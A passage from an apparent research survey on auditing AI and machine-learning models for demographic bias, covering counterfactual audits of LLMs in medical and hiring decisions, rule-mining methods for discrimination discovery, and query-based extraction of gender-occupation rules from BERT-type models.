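Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases, each configuration being a model with a particular setting, such as reasoning switched on. They compared patients of four races and both sexes with a white man who had the same condition. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than white men.

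The evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings. The six-case study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. The 50 clinician-written cases gave tighter limits, ruling out a gap of more than 10 points in 229 of the 238 comparisons. For comparison, Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

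A gap of that size would therefore probably have shown up in most configurations. But about half of the configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time. The cases were not borderline for those models, so the audit could have missed a skew that affects only borderline patients.

Responses differed far more between models than between patients. On the clinician's cases, the share of responses that gave the white man the high opioid dose ranged from 6% for gemma3 12B to 93% for llama3.2 3B. A compressed copy of gemma3 on the researchers' own computer gave the high dose in 6% of responses, while a more precise copy on a commercial service gave it in 31%. The serving software and prompt format also differed, so compression may not be the cause. A hospital using one copy could not rely on an audit of the other.

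### Triage and medical exam questions

Other medical audits report much higher flip rates. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign emergency patients to one of five urgency levels. They built 9,346 pairs from a Boston hospital's records and changed the patient's sex and first name within each pair. The urgency level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between.

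Only Gemini-3-Flash had a measured noise floor. It was 0.4%, far below the model's flip rate of 11.7%, so noise cannot explain most of Gemini's changes. Without a noise floor for Nemotron, it is unclear how many of its changes were related to the patient's sex.

The direction of the changes is more informative than the flip rate. When Gemini's two answers differed, the woman received the less urgent level 1.34 times as often as the man. For Nemotron, the ratio was 0.92, so men received the less urgent level slightly more often. These ratios imply a net gap of about 1.7 percentage points against women for Gemini and 1.8 against men for Nemotron, even though Nemotron's flip rate was nearly four times as high. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of more than 150,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux, in which identical patients received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when described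 as women.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the strongest skew. When its answers for the male and female versions of a case differed, it gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. Its urgency levels predicted hospital admission almost equally well for men and women, so an auditor who checked only calibration would have missed the skew.

Removing the patient's name, age and sex cut Gemini's flip rate to 0.5%, close to its noise floor. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the flip rate in four of the five and reduced all five models' agreement with the levels hospital staff had assigned.

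Flip rates on medical exam questions are harder to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added a description of the patient's demographic group before each question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Several descriptions changed more than 60% of the answers from one medical model, OpenBioLLM. But each comparison was with the question without a description, so the 20.3% reflects the added words as well as the group they named. It could also be mostly noise, since Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors of up to 23.7%.

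*Compared to What?* (2026) compared the effect of swapping the patient's gender with that of paraphrasing a single sentence. On 919 medical questions, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 14.1%. The paper also repeated an earlier experiment on demographic bias. For four of the five significant effects, a harmless change of wording had a significant effect too. A gender swap that changes 15% of answers is not evidence of a gender skew if a paraphrase changes nearly as many. Gender may still make a difference, since a real skew may add little to the number of changed answers.

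### The main results together

The results are in different units, so the table shows direction better than it shows relative size.

| Audit | Models | Output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Phone screen, yes or no | White names +2.12 points; men +1.92 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models (12 for gender) | Phone screen, yes or no | From no clear gap to +3.01 points for Black names and +5.80 for women |
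| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score out of 100, compared with white men | Black women +0.38; white women +0.22; Black men −0.30 |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 models | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women moderately higher; minority candidates generally higher |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7 older models | Hiring and pay | Women about 14% more likely to be hired, but with lower pay in most models |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models | Salary estimate | Men +0.98% to +2.82% |
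| Rozado | 22 models | Choice between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | 6 small models | Job fit, 1 to 10 | Women −0.13 or +0.42, depending on the advert; white candidates lowest with both kinds |
| *Minimal But Conditional* | 3 models | Résumé evaluation | Very small effects of race and gender |
| Young and Matthews (pain) | 17 models | Pain rating and opioids | None of 1,386 comparisons survived correction |
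| Young and Matthews (triage) | 5 models | Urgency level | 9.9% to 43.8% flipped; two models disfavoured women, one slightly disfavoured men, two were near parity |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 6 models | Exam answers | 20.3% changed after a demographic description |
| *Compared to What?* | Not compared by model here | Exam answers | 14.9% changed with gender, 14.1% with a paraphrase |

### Why the audits disagree

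Five of the hiring audits tested GPT-3.5 and got different results, so differences between models cannot explain all of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 favoured men in Gao and colleagues' phone screens and Keita and colleagues' salary estimates, but favoured women in the scores collected by An and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues. In Gerszberg and colleagues' audit, it favoured women for hiring and men for pay.

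Audits of GPT-3.5 may disagree partly because OpenAI released several versions of it. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same version, one of which found extensive gender and racial biases while the other found none. The design of an audit must therefore also matter a good deal.

The choice of output matters, because women do better on questions about whom to hire and worse on questions about pay. This may be because hiring questions resemble the situations in which developers train models to avoid discrimination, while pay questions lead models to reproduce the wage gaps in their training text. None of these audits tests this explanation.

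The cut-off between acceptance and rejection also affects the measured gap. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected only 9% of Gao and colleagues' candidates, so its gap reflects how it treated those it considered weakest. Claude 3 Haiku rejected 75%, so its gap reflects how it treated much stronger candidates. If a model favoured one group among weak candidates and another among strong ones, audits at these two cut-offs would disagree even if they tested the same model.

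Audits can also disagree because they vary different cues. In Keita and colleagues' main audit, GPT-4o-mini estimated higher salaries for men, but the follow-up traced its gap to the wording of the descriptions and detected no contribution from the name, title and pronouns. An audit that changed only those three cues would therefore have missed a gap that appears when the descriptions differ in realistic ways.

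Some of the findings seem to conflict only because the audits used different sample sizes. An audit with 1,000 pairs would probably have missed most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models.

### Whether tuning reversed an older skew

Gao and colleagues suggest that their results reflect changes in how developers tune models after initial training on large amounts of text. On this account, early models reproduced a preference for white names found in that text, later tuning pushed models towards minority names, and better tuning has since moved them towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring white names, GPT-4o-mini favouring Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showing no clear gap.

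The pain audit offers some indirect support. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate modern tuning, treated patients differently by race and gender. In their own audit, average pain ratings were slightly higher for Black patients than for white patients in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated race, and in 12 of 17 when only a name suggested it. This would fit if tuning had taught models to be careful when race is mentioned, but Young and Matthews did not test that explanation.

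The main weakness of the argument is that Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues tested several from that generation, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that the models generally favoured women and minority candidates. If so, later tuning had no general preference for white men to reverse. The skew in pay has not reversed either. In Keita and colleagues' audit, the recruiter's estimates favoured men by 1.4% in GPT-3.5 and by 1.2% in the newer GPT-4o-mini.

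Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, which they take as a sign of a common cause. The correlation, calculated from their published gaps, is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both results. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.07, so the racial gap hardly predicts the gender gap among the later models.

The last step, towards neutrality, is also doubtful for models from developers other than OpenAI. The newest model in the audit, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, more than most of the 2024 models did. Two Llama models released four months apart in 2024 had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, but they differed greatly in size, which could affect the gap as much as tuning does.

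All of this evidence is correlational, because developers change the training text, size and tuning together from one model to the next. A better test would run the same pairs through one model before and after tuning. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that models released since 2024 have rarely favoured white or male names when given a short prompt and asked for a yes-or-no hiring decision. Tuning is a plausible reason.

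### Small gaps and many applicants

A gap of one or two percentage points can affect many people if employers use a model widely. With GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap, 100,000 Black-named applicants would receive about 2,100 fewer phone screens than 100,000 otherwise identical white-named applicants. With Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap, 100,000 men would receive 5,800 fewer than 100,000 otherwise identical women. If many employers used the same model, applicants could not avoid its skew by applying elsewhere.

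The effect on one person is smaller but can add up over a job search. An and colleagues considered an employer that accepts everyone who scores at least 80, which about 35% of their candidates did. Compared with similar white men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, while Black women were 1.7 points more likely and white women 1.4 points more likely. Over 50 applications, a candidate would pass roughly 17 screens, and a Black man would pass about 0.7 fewer than a similar white man.

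Applied to the US labour force, these gaps would affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men, according to VoxDev. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, since a 1.4-point gap affects 820,000 white women only if about 59 million of them go through the same screening.

Small differences in pay also add up. If an employer paid what the models in Keita and colleagues' audit suggested, 10,000 women would together earn between $7.6 million and $27 million less per year than 10,000 men with the same qualifications.

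The gaps may be larger or smaller in real use, where prompts are longer and recruiters can overrule the model. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

An employer is unlikely to notice a small skew in its own records. At a 35% pass rate, it would need about 18,000 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point gap, even if the groups were equally qualified.

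## Mining rules from records of a model's decisions

Rule mining software searches a table of a model's past decisions for groups that fared unusually well or badly. It can find a skew that nobody suspected, such as one that affects only older women who want a car loan, whereas a counterfactual audit covers only the groups and cues that the auditor thought to test. Unlike a name swap, though, rule mining cannot show that group membership caused the difference.

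### Support, confidence and extended lift

An association rule links one or more conditions to an outcome, for example "if an applicant is a woman from Leeds, the employer refuses her". Two numbers describe it:

support = records that meet the conditions and have the outcome ÷ all records

confidence = records that meet the conditions and have the outcome ÷ records that meet the conditions

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 job applicants, 200 of them from Leeds. It refused 50 of those 200, so the rule "Leeds → refused" has a support of 5% and a confidence of 25%. The 200 included 80 women, and the employer refused 36 of them. Adding "woman" to the conditions gives a support of 3.6% and a confidence of 45%.

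To compare two such rules, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, introduced a measure called extended lift:

extended lift = confidence with the protected attribute ÷ confidence without it = 45% ÷ 25% = 1.8

The refusal rate for women from Leeds was thus 1.8 times the rate for all applicants from Leeds. This figure understates the gap between the sexes because both rates include the women. The employer refused 14 of the 120 men, or 11.7%, so the women's refusal rate was 3.9 times the men's.

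Extended lift also depends on which outcome is used in the rule. In one set of bank customers that Ruggieri and colleagues examined, 84.6% of the women who were not single had a good credit rating, compared with 96.3% of all customers. The extended lift for good ratings is therefore 0.88, a seemingly mild disparity, while the lift for bad ratings is 4.15 (15.4% compared with 3.7%). A stricter version of their test checks both outcomes for this reason.

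Checking every combination of conditions would take too long on a large table, so many programs use an algorithm called Apriori. The auditor sets a minimum group size, and the algorithm starts with single conditions, then moves to pairs and longer combinations. A combination can never be more common than any of its parts, so if the minimum is 50 records and only 40 applicants are over 60, the algorithm skips every combination that includes "over 60".

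### Discrimination discovery

Ruggieri and colleagues used these measures for what they call discrimination discovery. The analyst lists the protected attributes, mines every rule above a minimum support, and flags those whose extended lift reaches a chosen threshold, such as 3.

They tried this on a public table of 1,000 German bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. With a minimum support of 1%, the search produced 1.45 million rules that included a protected attribute. With a minimum of 0.3%, or three customers, it produced 20 million. Most of these rules overlap heavily, and many of the most striking ones are based on very few people. One rule with an extended lift of 9 concerned customers over 52 who had large savings and one to four years in their job. Only 18 customers of any age had those savings and that length of employment, and the only two with bad ratings were also the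 only two over 52.

The search also found skews in favour of protected groups. In one small group, all five women had good ratings, a rate 2.14 times that of customers in similar circumstances.

Extended lift does not test whether chance could explain such a result. *Unveiling Systematic Biases in Decisional Processes* (Genga, Allodi and Zannone, 2019) reports that Pedreschi and colleagues, in other work, calculated a confidence interval for each measure and judged the rule by the interval's lower end. This guards against rules based on two customers, but not against a real difference with an innocent explanation.

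### When a legitimate factor explains the gap

In the Leeds example, suppose that 100 people applied for an office job and 100 for a warehouse job. The office applicants were 72 women and 28 men, and the employer refused half of each group, 36 women and 14 men. It accepted everyone for the warehouse because it was short of staff. The totals are the same as before, but the extended lift for women among the office applicants is 1.

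Regression can reveal this because it estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant:

refusal rate = c + β₁ × woman + β₂ × office job

β₁ is 33 percentage points when the equation includes only sex. When the job is added, β₁ falls to zero and β₂ is 50 points.

It is hard to know which factors to include in a regression, so Genga and colleagues use rule mining to suggest them. They turn each mined rule into a regression on the attributes it contains. They then compare each simple regression with versions that have more attributes, and keep an added attribute only if it significantly improves the fit. An investigator can then look into the factors that have significant effects in the remaining regressions.

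The regressions can include interactions, which are extra effects for people who combine two attributes, but these are easy to misread. In an invented credit-risk example, Genga and colleagues give coefficients of 0.2 for being unemployed, −1.2 for being a woman and 1.1 for being both. All three apply to an unemployed woman, so her odds of a high-risk rating are e^(0.2 − 1.2 + 1.1) ≈ 1.1 times those of an employed man. Genga and colleagues instead take the interaction coefficient alone to mean that the risk triples for unemployed women, since e^1.1 ≈ 3.0.

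*Association Rule Mining Meets Regression Analysis* (2022) presents a fuller version of the method and tests it on artificial hiring records with planted age discrimination. Mining alone produced an average of 12.9 rules per run, and regression cut these to 2.1 significant effects. The shorter list generally had a higher share of useful leads, but it missed the affected group somewhat more often.

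On the German credit data, a typical run reduced nearly 6,000 rules to about 27 effects. Age appeared in several rules but had no clear effect in the regressions, which casts doubt on rules like the one based on two older customers. Foreign workers were less likely to get a good rating, by up to 80% in many of the models, and single men were more likely to get one than women who were not single.

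Regression can adjust only for factors in the records, and adjusting for the wrong factor can hide a skew. If the employer in Leeds had steered women towards the office job, the job assignment would be part of the unequal treatment, and adjusting for it would hide the skew.

### Finding proxies with outside data

Records often omit race, but outside data can sometimes supply it. Ruggieri and colleagues invent a New York lender that gives a bad credit rating to 25% of applicants in the city and 95% of those in one neighbourhood. In their example, census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black.

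Out of 100 applicants there, 95 have bad ratings and five do not. If the applicants match the census, 80 of them are Black. Even if all five with good ratings are Black, the other 75 Black applicants have bad ones, which is 94% of the 80. In general,

lowest possible rate for the group = 1 − (1 − rate for the neighbourhood) ÷ group's share of the neighbourhood

This is at least 3.7 times the citywide rate, so the neighbourhood acts as a proxy for race. The calculation doesn't show that the lender treats Black residents worse than their white neighbours, at least 75% of whom also have bad ratings. The result is also much weaker when the pattern is less extreme. If 60% of the neighbourhood's applicants had bad ratings, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants would be 50%.

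### Fair on each attribute, unfair in combination

A model can have equal selection rates for men and women, and for younger and older people, but still disadvantage younger women. Suppose it accepts these shares of four equally large groups:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 20% | 80% |
| Men | 80% | 20% |

The model accepts half of the women, half of the men, half of the younger applicants and half of the older ones, so an audit that checked sex and age separately would show no disparity.

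Kearns and colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). Their remedy, subgroup fairness, sets a limit γ that applies to every subgroup S in a large collection. For selection rates, the condition is

share of people in S × |overall selection rate − selection rate in S| ≤ γ

For the younger women, the left side is 0.25 × |0.50 − 0.20| = 0.075. Multiplying by the group's size keeps tiny groups with noisy rates from dominating the audit, but it also gives small minorities little protection. A group with 1% of the population could have a 60-percentage-point gap, and its value would be only 0.006.

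Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation is as hard as finding a rule that predicts labels at least slightly better than chance, a standard problem in learning theory. The two problems are related because if a model treats a group differently, membership of that group helps predict the model's decisions. In the table, neither sex nor age alone predicts a decision better than a coin toss, but guessing "rejected" for younger women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 65% of the time.

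According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), no known method solves this problem quickly in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice. The survey also cites 2019 work in which common fairness corrections often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

### Searching a neural network's decisions

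Rule mining needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on a neural network as well as on a bank's files. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *TestSGD*, built a black-box tool for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. It divides continuous attributes such as age into ten equal ranges, then forms rules from combinations of protected attributes, such as "male, white, aged 40 to 59".
2. It discards combinations that cover less than 5% of the training data.
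3. It generates at least 1,000 inputs that fit the rule and as many that do not, by making tiny changes to real records. It adds more until the margin of error is no more than five percentage points.
4. It runs the network on all of them and ranks the rules by the difference in prediction rates.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight small networks, six trained on tabular data and two on text. One network predicted that 84.5% of Asian or Black men would pass the bar exam, against 99.5% of everyone else. The largest gap was in a network trained on COMPAS data. It labelled 20.7% of men aged 40 or over who were Hispanic or of "other" race as high-risk, against 83.1% of everyone else.

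The COMPAS result favours these men, because they have a lower rate of high-risk labels, but the paper describes it as discrimination against them. The score is an absolute difference, so readers need the two underlying rates to see which group has the higher one. Retraining reduced the gap to 4.2 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but did so by raising the men's high-risk rate to 80.9%.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the 5% minimum to 10% for the bar exam network, the largest gap they could find fell from 15 points to one. The minimum applies only to the group in the rule, not to the people outside it. In a network that predicts which bank clients will open a term deposit, the top rule compared clients aged 10 to 89 with those aged 90 or over. A thousand slightly altered copies of a few very old clients are much weaker evidence than a thousand different clients, so the stated margin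 of error is probably too small.

*Fairpriori* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) avoids generated inputs by building the fairness measure into the Apriori search. Each record adds one or zero to a numerator and to a denominator, and the tool divides the totals for every group it counts. If the measure is precision, the numerator counts correct positive predictions and the denominator counts all positive predictions. In a test on 101,762 hospital records, which covered groups defined by up to three conditions and containing at least 10% of the records, Fairpriori took 29 seconds and TestSGD took 59 minutes.

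Their case study used a simple model trained on COMPAS data, in which the positive outcome was a low-risk label.

| Measure | African American men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with a low-risk label | 36.4% | 55.8% |
| Share of those labelled low-risk who did not reoffend | 67.6% | 76.7% |

By the first measure, the model is harsher on African American men. The second measure shows a skew in the opposite direction, because African American men with a low-risk label reoffended more often than others with that label, though Zhou and colleagues read it as a smaller skew in the same direction. The direction of the skew also depended on the measure in the earlier dispute over COMPAS.

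By default, the tool ignores any group that makes up less than half of the data, so an audit can easily miss minorities. In the case study, it found no combinations until Zhou and colleagues lowered the minimum to 25%.

### Continuous attributes

Both tools work with categories, so someone has to divide age or income into ranges first. A badly placed boundary can hide a skew. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) needs no ranges because it adapts a method from educational testing that works without them.

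Take an essay-scoring model and 600 students aged 13 to 18. For each student, the auditor calculates the error R, which is the model's score minus the correct score. The auditor then sorts the students by age and keeps a running total:

W(k) = sum of (R − average R) over the k youngest students ÷ (s × √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of students. If errors are unrelated to age, W moves more than 1.36 from zero in only about 5% of audits. If the model scores everyone under 15 too low by 0.3 points, and its other errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, W falls to about −3.4 at age 15 and then climbs back. The method splits the students at age 15 and repeats the test within each part, using any other attributes in the data.

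A second running total, of squared errors, shows whether the model is more erratic for one group. A model that consistently marks non-native speakers down needs a different remedy from one that scores some of them accurately and others almost at random. Debelak suggests collecting more data on the group if the model is erratic.

In simulations like the essay example, the method detected the skew every time. SliceLine, an earlier tool that needs categories, flagged something in only 7% of runs when ages were grouped into four bands. In simulations with no skew, Debelak's method raised a false alarm in 2% to 5% of runs. It was less reliable for small groups. In simulations with 500 people, it detected a skew of 0.25 points in 91% of runs when the affected group had 100 people and in 32% when it had 50.

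Like ordinary rule mining, the method also has difficulty with related factors. When the model gave lower marks to essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics, the method identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of runs.

Debelak also tried the method on real census records, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. He added an error to the predictions for everyone under 25, and the method detected a skew related to age. When he grouped ages by decade, the method put the boundary at 35 instead of 25. The method should also work on a neural network, since it needs only predictions from the model. But it must compare them with the correct answers, which are often missing.

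### The cost of a wide search

The number of possible rules grows very quickly. With ten attributes of five values each, there are

- 10 × 5 = 50 rules with one condition
- 45 × 25 = 1,125 rules with two conditions
- 120 × 125 = 15,000 rules with three conditions

That makes 16,175 rules. If the model had no skew and the auditor tested each rule at the 5% level, about 809 would look significant by chance. With no limit on the number of conditions per rule, there would be about 60 million rules.

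Correcting for multiple tests, as in counterfactual audits, removes most false alarms but makes real skews harder to detect. Auditors can instead mine rules from half of the records and test the promising ones on the other half. Of 809 false alarms, about 40 would pass the second test by chance, so some correction is still necessary, but for hundreds of rules rather than thousands.

Rules with more conditions also cover fewer people, which makes their selection rates less precise. If 10,000 records are spread evenly across attributes with five values each, a rule with three conditions covers 80 people, and a selection rate of 50% among them has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. Adding a fourth condition reduces the group to 16 people.

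*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for the group with the largest violation as an optimisation problem, which avoids checking every group one by one. A standard solver can often finish the search with proof that no worse group exists. One of the paper's five census datasets has 12 protected attributes and 56,008,799 possible subgroups. For groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes, the search consistently found larger violations than GerryFair, an algorithm by Kearns and colleagues. GerryFair could therefore pass a model that breaks the chosen limit.

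This helps an auditor find the worst group in the records. But the worst of 56 million groups will look bad by chance in almost any sample, so the auditor still needs fresh records to confirm the result.

### Turning text and images into attributes

Rule mining requires a table with many records and a column for each attribute, so an auditor working with CVs or photographs has to create the columns first.

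For text, Zhang and colleagues treated the presence of each of 48 identity terms, covering gender and sexuality, race, religion and age, as an attribute. They tested a network that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. It labelled 13.0% of comments containing both "gay" and "taoist" as toxic, compared with 6.5% of other comments. To get enough examples, they swapped one term for another, which can produce odd sentences such as "I am a gay", so bad grammar may explain part of a gap. An auditor also can't use a word list to find out who wrote a comment. That takes information from outside the text, such as the writer's age and native language in Debelak's essay example.

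Two audits from 2026 described earlier use similar conversions. Aslam and colleagues turned photographs into attributes by using grades for lighting and sharpness. Pan and colleagues turned stories into lists of traits but did not mine combinations of traits.

The resulting rules are only as reliable as the conversion. If the software that labels skin tone makes more mistakes in poor light, a rule about dark-skinned people in dim photographs may partly reflect those mistakes.

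## Extracting rules by questioning the network

An auditor who has black-box access to a model but no past decisions to analyze can build rules from the model's answers to chosen inputs. Each input can depend on the earlier answers.

### Two kinds of query

The theory behind this goes back to 1988, when the computer scientist Dana Angluin described a learner that identifies unknown rules by asking two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the rules accept a particular example. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed set of rules is correct and, if not, receives a counterexample, which is a case the proposed rules get wrong. Membership queries alone are generally not enough, because many different sets of rules can fit a limited number of examples.

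In 1992, Angluin and two colleagues published a fast method for learning Horn rules. A Horn rule can have several conditions but at most one conclusion, as in "if A and B, then C". A rule with no conclusion means that its conditions can't all be true together. Horn rules allow no exceptions, so in rule-mining terms they have a confidence of 100%.

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, adapted the method to models that fill in a missing word. Their questions were sentences such as "____ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". An example is a person with a gender, a birth period, a place and an occupation, and the model accepts it if its preferred pronoun matches the gender. The method could learn a rule about nurses as follows:

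1. It starts with no rules, so it accepts everybody. A male nurse born after 1970 in Africa is a counterexample, because the model prefers "she" for that sentence.
2. It adds a narrow rule that this exact combination is impossible.
3. A male nurse born before 1875 in Europe is a second counterexample. The two cases share only "nurse" and "male", so the method tries a nurse with an unknown birth period and place. If the model still prefers "she", the rule becomes "nurse and male: impossible".

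Counterexamples of the opposite kind weaken rules that are too strict. Suppose the method has the rule "no singer is male" but then finds singers for whom the model prefers "he". If all of them were born before 1875, the method changes the rule to "if a singer is male, he was born before 1875".

### Imitating the second query

A network can answer a membership query but not an equivalence query. To confirm that a set of rules is right, the auditor would have to compare it with the network on every possible input, and each extra yes-or-no attribute can double the number of inputs. Blum and colleagues therefore use a standard substitute. They test the rules on a random batch of examples and accept them if the network agrees on every one.

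This gives up certainty for a guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the rules disagree with the network on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn in the same way. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) gives the batch size for the i-th check:

batch size = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

If ε and δ are both 5%, the first check needs 74 examples and the hundredth needs 1,447. The batches grow because each check gives bad rules another chance to pass by luck. The formula halves the allowed probability of such a pass with each check, which keeps the total below δ.

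Blum and colleagues capped the number of checks at 50, 100 or 200, so their rules have no such guarantee, as Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*.

Another difficulty is that a network need not behave like a set of Horn rules. Suppose a model prefers "he" for singers who were born before 1875 or come from Asia, and "she" for all other singers. Describing this pattern fully requires a rule that concludes "born before 1875 or from Asia", and a Horn rule cannot have an "or" in its conclusion. Angluin's original method might add and delete the same rule forever. Blum and colleagues' version detects such cases and sets them aside, so it always finishes, though it can take a very long time if there are many of them. The result is the closest description Horn rules allow, but it leaves out any pattern that needs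 an "or" in the conclusion.

### Rules from four BERT-type models

Blum and colleagues questioned the base and large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019. The sentences combined five birth periods, nine places and ten occupations, and the researchers ran the method ten times for each model and cap. With up to 200 checks, all ten runs on all four models produced these five rules:

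- nurse and male: impossible
- priest and female: impossible
- mathematician and female: impossible
- footballer and female: impossible
- banker and female: impossible

"Impossible" overstates what the models did. In one of the nurse sentences, the model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%. A split of 51% to 49% would have produced the same rule, so an auditor who wants to measure the size of a skew still needs something like the pronoun score.

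The agreement between runs shows that the method is stable, but the stereotypes were already known. Blum and colleagues picked the ten occupations because a pronoun test had shown clear skews in them.

The two base models ruled out women in six occupations, but nursing was the only occupation in which they ruled out men in every case. Blum and colleagues conclude that bias concerning women is more widespread. Another possible explanation is that these models are more likely to predict "he" in general, and only an occupation as strongly associated with women as nursing reverses this. A score that corrects for the model's default pronoun can distinguish between the two explanations, which the rules cannot do.

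Some of the less consistent rules combined attributes, such as occupation and birth period. RoBERTa-base had the rule that a singer born between 1951 and 1970 could not be female, and RoBERTa-large had the rule that such a singer could not be male, each in eight of ten runs. An average score for singers would not show that the models differ on this age group.

Finding such combinations took a long time:

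| Maximum checks | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 | 3.2 hours | 5.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 200 | 12.0 hours | 15.0 hours | 12.9 hours | 15.7 hours |

These are averages for a single run. Blum and colleagues recommend several runs with 100 checks over fewer runs with 200. But with 100 checks, only one of the rules that appeared in at least seven runs involved anything besides gender and occupation, so that setting loses most of the combinations.

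This experiment also probably didn't need a learning method. Even counting "unknown" as a value, the template allows only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences. Ozaki and colleagues' timings for similar sentences work out to about 1.6 seconds each for a base model, so trying all 660 would take about 18 minutes. The two teams used different computers, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 18 minutes and 12 hours.

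### Decision trees with a guarantee

Ozaki and colleagues questioned the same four models but summarised the answers as a small decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the person a nurse?", that ends in a prediction. Their tree is a surrogate model, meaning that it imitates a more complex model.

The TREPAC method draws random sentences from a template and records which pronoun the model prefers for each. It then builds a decision tree one question at a time, choosing the attribute that best separates the "he" sentences from the "she" sentences. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit or makes few enough mistakes on the sample.

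The sample size comes from a formula that allows for some mistakes:

m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(H × (k + 1) × ε^(1 − k) ÷ δ) + k] + k

Here m is the number of sentences, H is the number of possible trees and k is the number of mistakes the tree may make on the sample. The other two symbols have the same meaning as before. Ozaki and colleagues used five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations, which makes 22 yes-or-no features. For trees with three questions, they set H to 3^22, or about 31 billion. With k = 10, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the logarithm is

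ln(3^22) + ln 11 + ln(0.2^−9) + ln(1/0.1) = 24.17 + 2.40 + 14.48 + 2.30 = 43.35

m ≥ 5 × (43.35 + 10) + 10 = 276.8

So the auditor needs 277 sentences. A tree that disagreed with the model on 20% of sentences would get about 55 of these wrong on average. Its chance of getting ten or fewer wrong is about 1 in 10^15. Even with 31 billion possible trees, the chance that any bad one would pass is about 1 in 30,000, so the formula is very conservative in this case.

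The guarantee applies only if the finished tree makes no more than ten mistakes on the sample, and very small trees may make more. Ozaki and colleagues' trees needed at least ten questions to get down to five mistakes.

The trees agreed with Blum and colleagues' rules. Occupation mattered most for the choice of pronoun. Among the most common rules from the trees, half assigned "she" to nurses, 18% assigned "he" to industrialists and 16% assigned "he" to footballers.

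### How much the guarantee is worth

The template allowed only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences, and Ozaki and colleagues tried them all as a check. Across all 360, the disagreement between trees with ten questions and the model averaged from 0.9% for BERT-large to 5.6% for RoBERTa-base, far below the 20% limit. But the formula required a sample of 409 sentences for trees of that size, more than the template can produce, so the sample contained repeats. Listing the model's answers to all 360 sentences would have taken fewer queries and produced no errors.

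An error allowance of 20% is also loose for an audit. It permits errors on 72 of the 360 sentences, and each occupation appears in only 45, so a tree could be wrong on every sentence about a nurse and still meet the guarantee. Reducing the allowance to 5%, with the other settings unchanged, would raise the required sample to 1,327 sentences.

Finally, the guarantee covers only sentences drawn at random from one template, a tiny part of what the model can do. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a template's grammatical tense changed the measured link between gender and occupation. A tree that is accurate for "was born in Europe and is a nurse" may not be accurate for "will work as a nurse", let alone for a CV. Even testing every sentence in the template would not show whether the tree is accurate outside it.

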